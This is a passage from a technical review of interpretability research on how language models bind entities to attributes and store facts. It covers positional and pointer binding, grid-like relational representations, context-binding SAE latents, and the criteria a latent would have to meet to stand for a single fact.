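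Later work complicates the account for longer prompts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 pairs and copied the vector at the last token from one prompt to another, using prompts designed so that the new answer would show what the vector contained. Suppose the vector comes from a prompt that asks about Ann, who is second in the list and loves pie. It is copied into a prompt that says Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. The answer should become "jam" if the vector carries a position, "ale" if it carries the name Ann, and "pie" if it carries a pointer to the word "pie".

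All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the middle of a list of 20, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the answers. A formula combining all three predicted Gemma-2-2B's answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Using position alone scored 0.44, and treating every item as equally likely scored 0.50. So even in this simple task, the information about one pair is spread over several signals.

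Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) extended the question to several relations at once in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. They generated short stories about three entities with four relations each, such as where a product was made, designed, exported and banned. They numbered the entities and relations in the order each story introduces them. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear method could recover both numbers from the activation vector of each attribute, using two to five dimensions. Plotted in two of these dimensions, the 12 attributes form a rough grid, with the entities along one direction and the relations along the other. The fit (R²) stayed at about 0.95 across 13 story patterns, including some where entities lack certain relations.

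They then moved the vector of an attribute across the grid. The model favoured that attribute most when its vector was in its own cell, and less as the vector moved away. In another test, the question gave an example instead of naming the relation, roughly "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Sean lives in Perm. Shifting the vector for "Perm" by one step along the relation direction raised the logit of Jose's attribute for the next relation and lowered the logit of the original answer. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

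The cell for the second entity and second relation contains France in one story and Berlin in another, so it doesn't stand for either fact. An SAE would also have trouble giving each cell its own latent, because a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. On a flat three-by-four grid, latents that read only those two dimensions could isolate the four corner cells but none of the other eight. Dai and colleagues didn't train SAEs, and extra dimensions could make the other cells separable. Their stories are also synthetic, and a grid fitted to one domain worked unevenly in others until they added an average shift between the domains.

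**Context-binding latents.** Sun and colleagues come closest to finding such marks among the latents of an SAE for a real language model. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found latents that fire on long stretches of text and come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each latent responds to different things in different texts. In one article, a pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

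The model continued texts of at least 400 tokens, with and without one latent of a pair strengthened. A language model then judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled more. When strengthening changed the verdict, it did so in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair and 76.5% for another. For the 11 best pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

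This pattern suggests that the latents mark whatever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they mark a general property that is hard to describe. They also say that their results don't prove a mechanism for pairing entities with attributes. A latent of this kind could look very specific in one document and mean something else in the next.

### What would count as a fact latent

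A latent for (Marie Curie, birth city, Warsaw) should meet three conditions:

- It fires on questions about Curie's birth city in all wordings.
- It stays silent on her other relations and on everyone else's birth city, including other people born in Warsaw.
- Removing it makes the model fail on this fact and no other.

The third condition separates a fact latent from its nearest alternatives. Suppose a test covers 1,000 people and six relations, and 20 of the people were born in Warsaw:

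| What the latent represents | Facts for which it fires | Facts the model could lose on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 6 | 6 |
| The relation "birth city" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Warsaw as a birth city | 20 | 20 |
| Marie Curie's birth city | 1 | 1 |

The third row matters because it would not be visible in many artificial data sets. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, gave every subject a different answer for each relation. In such data, a latent for "birth city is Warsaw" fires for only one person, so it looks exactly like a fact latent.

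False alarms are also a bigger problem for single facts than for relations. With four wordings per question, the test has 24,000 prompts, of which four are about Curie's birth city. A latent that fires on all four and on 0.1% of the others has 24 false alarms and a precision of 0.14.

The fact that Curie was born in Warsaw has only one subject, so the tester can't check the latent on other people and has to use new wordings instead. Four wordings are too few. Twenty would allow ten for finding the latent and ten for testing it. Some should replace the name with a description, such as "the discoverer of polonium", because a latent that activates only when both "Curie" and "born" appear might only be responding to those words. When removing the latent, the tester should record the probability the model assigns to "Warsaw" for each wording, because a single fact gives too few right and wrong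 answers to measure a drop in accuracy.

A latent could pass all these tests and still only combine a part for the person with a part for the relation, as in the penalty calculation. To check, the tester can estimate a direction for Curie from questions about her other relations and a direction for "birth city" from questions about other people. The tester then splits the latent's decoder direction into a combination of these two directions and a remainder. If removing only the remainder leaves the answer unchanged, the tester has not shown that the latent has any effect beyond those of the person and the relation.

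None of the studies discussed here has shown a latent that meets the three conditions. The closest work on stored facts suggests that the model combines concepts and relations instead. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues identified groups of SAE latents that fire together for a concept, such as a country, or for a relation, such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and strengthening a concept group and a relation group together produced answers that reflected both changes. If strengthening the groups for "China" and "language" can turn a question about the capital of France into one about the language of China, the model doesn't need a separate unit for each of the two facts.

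However, these were groups, and their success doesn't rule out latents that stand for single facts elsewhere in the same SAE. The penalty calculation suggests looking first at very common facts, such as the capital of France, in wide SAEs that allow few latents to fire at once.
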